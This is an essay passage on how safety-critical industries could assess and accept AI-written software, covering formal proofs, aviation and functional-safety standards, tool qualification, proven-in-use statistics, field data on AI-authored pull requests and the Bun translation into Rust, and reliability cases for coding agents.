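The economic case for proof is strongest when reliability targets are very strict. Demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower by testing takes ten times as many tests, but a proof takes the same amount of work whether the program will run for an hour or a billion hours. Most of that work used to be expert labor. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines that took years of expert work. Claude's proofs for 123 libraries took weeks, which is a large change even though they cover a much weaker property. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, considers formal verification already mainstream because of AI, although he notes that verified systems can still have bugs.

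Tolmach and Klaus argue that now that proofs are easier to produce, the bottleneck is writing specifications. For example, before anyone can prove that a queue shared by several processes is correct, somebody has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived and what happens if memory runs out. An agent can propose answers, but the proof checker can't verify that they match what users need.

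Both arguments are right, but for different kinds of software. "No input causes a crash" means nearly the same thing for every library, so one carefully checked definition can serve hundreds of proofs. Specifications for compression formats and security protocols can start from published standards. No such definition or standard exists for a request to make an export page less confusing, so tests with real users will remain better evidence than a proof.

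The braking controller falls between these cases. Engineers can state its deadlines and the range of its outputs precisely, but they also have to specify what it should do if a wheel sensor drops out while the car rolls backwards on ice. If they never considered that combination, their specification may require the wrong response, and the agent will prove that the controller always gives that response.

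## How safety-critical industries accept software

A company with a proof or a long test record for its braking controller still needs an assessor's approval before putting it in a car. Assessors in safety-critical industries seldom ask for a measured failure rate for software. Numerical targets, such as one dangerous failure in a billion hours, apply to the equipment as a whole. The standards mostly prescribe how to develop and check the software inside it.

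### Rules about process

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, grades programs from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where it would not affect safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, and Level D software must meet 26. Developers must, for example, trace the code to written requirements and have someone other than the author check much of the work. At Level A, their tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, a controller might brake when the pedal is down and the car is moving, or when an emergency signal is on. Four well-chosen tests can show that each of these three conditions can change the outcome by itself, but they can't reveal a fourth condition that the requirements left out.

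None of the objectives in DO-178C sets a failure rate. The standard gives no guidance on reliability models because its drafters didn't trust the results of the methods available to them.

IEC 61508 comes closer to requiring a failure rate. It assigns a safety integrity level to each safety function, such as emergency braking, and the software that carries out the function inherits that level. The standard recommends development methods, but as Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) point out in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, it doesn't require developers to demonstrate that the software achieves the corresponding failure rate. They knew of very few projects that had adequately demonstrated this to assessors, although they think it should be routine.

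Experts disagree about how much a good development process proves about the software. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, takes the large amount of safety-critical software in service as evidence that process-based approaches work. Ladkin argued in 2005 that nobody had shown a reliable correlation between following a process model and product quality. He had more confidence in mathematical development methods and cited the British company Praxis, which had measured 0.22 faults per thousand lines of code in a helicopter landing system and 0.04 in a smart-card system. The two views are compatible, because a good service record doesn't show how much the process contributed to it. That record also comes almost entirely from code that people wrote.

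### Qualify the tool or check its output

DO-330, a supplement to DO-178C, covers *tool qualification*, the process of showing that a tool is trustworthy enough for its job. Developers must qualify a tool if they use it to skip, reduce or automate a required step and don't verify its output. A tool that writes Level A code needs the strictest of five qualification levels, which is about as rigorous as the process for Level A software. For tools whose output becomes part of the final program, such as compilers, IEC 61508 similarly requires either evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or measures to control the failures it could cause.

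A company with AI-written code can therefore either qualify the coding agent as a tool or treat it as an untrusted author and verify everything it writes.

Qualification suits a conventional code generator, which translates a fixed design language by rules that engineers can specify and test. A coding agent accepts any request in ordinary English, and nobody can write down the correct output for every request. ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), a presentation from a project on Linux in safety-critical products, adds the objection that AI output is probabilistic, while qualification expects tools to be predictable. Unpredictability is a real difficulty, but even a perfectly repeatable agent could make the same mistake every time. A statistical demonstration at the levels practical today wouldn't solve the problem either. An agent known to fail at most 1% of the time could still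 get one unverified flight program in a hundred wrong.

Under the second option, the code has to meet the same objectives as a person's code, and the agent's own failure rate matters much less. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) described both options in a paper for a September conference of civil aviation authorities. It wrote that an AI tool may not need qualification if its users fully and independently verify the output. If they rely on unverified output in safety-related work, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This advice is about AI tools in general, not coding agents specifically.

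ELISA's presentation concludes that a human must stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes. EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and the warning matters here because developers can easily lose the independence that verification requires. For example, the presentation lists AI as a way to write requirements for existing code. If one agent writes a faulty program and a second derives the requirements from that code, the program will meet them despite its faults. Having an AI model verify the code also raises the original question again, because the verifier is then a tool whose output somebody relies on.

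More detailed rules are being prepared. EASA's main rulemaking proposal, from November 2025, concerns trustworthy AI in aviation. The trade publication Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal leaves generative AI for a later extension. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists AI-based tools as separate work for 2024 to 2027. For functional safety more broadly, ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) mentions a draft standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

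### Claims based on past use

IEC 61508 includes a statistical route. Developers use Annex D of Part 7, which covers existing software, to argue that a component is *proven in use*. Under the zero-failure formula, a component needs 30 million hours without a failure to support a limit of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, the upper end of SIL 3, with 95% confidence, or 46 million hours with 99% confidence.

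Ladkin and Littlewood argue that a long failure-free record generally can't justify a SIL 3 claim, because the formula used to support the claim is valid only under conditions that operating records rarely satisfy. They describe a typical client who wants to use an operating system for a SIL 3 function and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours. The client proposes to put that number into the formula and claim SIL 3, since it is more than twice the 46 million hours required.

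| Condition | How a real record can violate it |
|---|---|
| Future inputs have the same distribution as past ones | A rare input in the new application switches the program into a maintenance mode that never appears in the logs |
| Each run starts from a known state and doesn't depend on earlier runs | The Linux kernel leaves part of its memory uninitialized at startup, as a source of random numbers |
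| Somebody detected and recorded every failure | One failure hides another |
| The chance of failure is constant | An update changes the program partway through the record |
| Nothing in the surroundings affects the result unnoticed | Developers believed their program didn't depend on GPS, but it stopped working properly when assessors jammed the signal |

They insist that the two distributions of inputs be identical. For an operating system, they treat everything that arrives between startup and shutdown as one input, and conclude that the same long sequences would have to occur again. The mathematics requires only that new inputs come from the same distribution; they needn't repeat the old ones, just as an agent's next task needn't be one of the 299 in its test. Engineers can adjust the limit for a moderate change in the mixture of inputs, but not for inputs missing from the record, such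 as the one that triggers the maintenance mode. The objection to the client's claim therefore still holds.

Some software meets the conditions. A reactor protection system may return to the same initial state after each demand, so one demand can't affect the next. A program with memory can also qualify if engineers treat all its inputs since the last reset as a single input.

AI-written components can build up a service record in the same way, provided nobody changes them. Ten thousand copies running continuously accumulate 30 million hours of operation in 125 days. An agent that updates the component every two weeks would reset the record each time, unless its developers could show that the change did not affect the relevant behavior.

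### The case for measuring anyway

Ashmore, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that leaving software out of the calculation also has a drawback. In his example, a system fails if a software component and its mechanical backup both fail, or if a third part fails. The backup has a failure rate of 10⁻² and the third part 10⁻⁵. Engineers often give the software an implausibly low rate, such as 10⁻³¹, because they have no measured one. If we treat these rates as independent probabilities, the rate chosen for the software has a large effect on the system's calculated probability of failure.

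| Assumed software failure probability | Software and backup both fail | Third part fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³¹ | 10⁻³³ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

Under the first assumption, engineers would focus on the third part. If the second assumption is closer to the truth, perfecting the third part would reduce the total by only 9%, while making the software ten times more reliable would reduce it by over 80%.

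Ashmore also shows that measurement can be practical. His team tested a control algorithm already in service, using an executable specification as the oracle, and ran 320 tests per second on each core of an ordinary processor. With 32 cores, the 4.61 million tests needed to support a limit of one failure in a million at 99% confidence would take less than eight minutes. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has 134 million possible inputs, and the same machine could test them all in under four hours. Testing every input requires no assumption about which inputs are common, so Ladkin and Littlewood's first condition no longer matters.

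Ashmore acknowledges that the requirements may be wrong and that millions of hours of real-time testing are barely plausible. He thinks standards are unlikely to require measurement because it won't suit every program, and that a developer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. He needs an estimate accurate only to within about a factor of ten, which is enough to decide which part to improve. In a SIL claim, however, a tenfold error would put the component in the wrong level.

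### What field data show

Companies now use AI-written code on a large scale, so its results in service are a possible source of evidence about its reliability. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly.

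He and his colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair, but the evidence doesn't show that the failure rate stayed the same. Developers revert a change only if they notice a fault and choose to undo the change instead of repairing it. Suppose 5% of changes are faulty and developers revert a fifth of those, so reverts equal 1% of changes. If the faulty share doubles to 10% but developers revert only a tenth of the faulty changes, reverts still equal 1% of changes.

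People at this company were reviewing code less closely. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, a 2026 analysis of 224 organizations, also found a decline in human review. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for pull requests with traceable AI use, and to 46% for the others.

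Growth in output also hides faults, because reverts come later than the changes they undo. If developers revert 2% of changes a month after making them, and output doubles from 1,000 changes to 2,000 in that month, the 20 reverts are only 1% of the new total. Total pull requests at the company roughly tripled, so even if the share of faulty ones stayed the same, about three times as many faults would reach users. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, more than the estimated 1.8-fold growth in pull requests overall. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones from AI.

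*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, and the translation took 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude. When he merged the new version on May 14, it passed the whole test suite on all six platforms, including more than 60,000 tests on Linux.

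By July 8 the team had found and fixed 19 regressions. In one, the agent had placed a necessary operation inside a check that the new language removes from finished builds, so the program worked in debug builds but hot reloading could fail for users. In another, a placeholder value lowered the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which real projects exceeded. The 60,000 tests were not a random sample of real use. If they had been, passing them all would have supported a failure probability below about one in 20,000.

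Nineteen regressions in 535,496 lines is about 0.035 per thousand lines. Comparing this with Praxis's best figure, which is slightly higher, would be misleading because Claude was translating a working program. The 19 don't include faults it copied from the original, such as an off-by-one error in the code that stored the filenames. The count also covers only problems found within eight weeks.

Those 19 were found before the first stable release, *Bun 1.4* (2026), on August 20, but the new code was already in wide use. Willison (2026) found it in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and inferred that it was running on millions of devices. *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), released on September 4, fixed 202 issues, but its notes don't separate faults introduced by the translation from older ones. Bun 1.4.2 then fixed a fault that 1.4.1 had introduced. That many devices could quickly accumulate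 the operating hours needed to support a strict reliability claim, but nobody has published how long they ran or how many failures went unreported.

Pan and colleagues analyzed 479 occasions on which self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode. Manufacturers rank differently by total events than by events per mile. Events also tend to cluster, which makes trends less certain than they look. Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but after allowing for clustering, they couldn't distinguish the change from zero. For a coding agent, the equivalent of miles would be the number of tasks or tool calls, and for a finished program it would be hours or demands.

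### The reliability case

A *reliability case* is a written argument that connects a claim to its evidence and lists the conditions under which the evidence no longer holds. Developers who write one must defend the assumptions that the client with 100 million hours omitted. Pan and colleagues' version includes the system's intended function, its operating conditions, the definition of failure, the test results, the monitoring plan and the limits of the argument. For a maintenance agent, the case might look like this.

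| Part | Example | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | At most 1% of delivered changes are wrong, at 95% confidence | A stricter definition of "wrong" |
| Scope | Requests to one codebase, in last year's proportions | A new type of request |
| Configuration | A named model version, with fixed prompts, tools and permissions | A change to any of these |
| Test results | 299 random tasks, all correct | Discovery that one of the changes was wrong after all |
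| Grading | Expert review, with an audit showing that it misses almost nothing | Less time per review, or unfamiliar kinds of mistakes |
| Monitoring | 25 graded tasks a week | More failures than the claim allows |

Some of these events only weaken the claim. For example, if one of the 299 changes proves wrong, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

A new model version undermines more of the earlier test evidence than a repair to an ordinary program does. After a repair, developers can sometimes show that most demands still use unchanged code. A new model may behave differently on any task, so nobody can identify tasks to which the old results still apply. The code of finished programs hasn't changed, however, so their own test records and proofs remain valid even if the company retires the model that wrote them.

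At 25 graded tasks a week, testing a model against a 1% limit takes 12 weeks and a 0.1% limit takes more than two years, so a new model can easily be released before testing ends. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so a company that began testing Opus 4.5 against the 1% limit on its release day would have finished at about the time Opus 4.6 appeared. The company could keep using the old version, or it could test each new one in a day or two on a private, representative set of tasks and divide the permitted error among the versions it tries.

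Reliability is even harder to demonstrate for agents that learn from their own work. Pan and colleagues treat every self-update that an agent keeps as a repair, which needs its own version number and fresh tests. An agent that saved a lesson after each task would change 298 times during a 299-task test. Its owner would have to freeze its memory during the test and during the work that the reliability claim covers.
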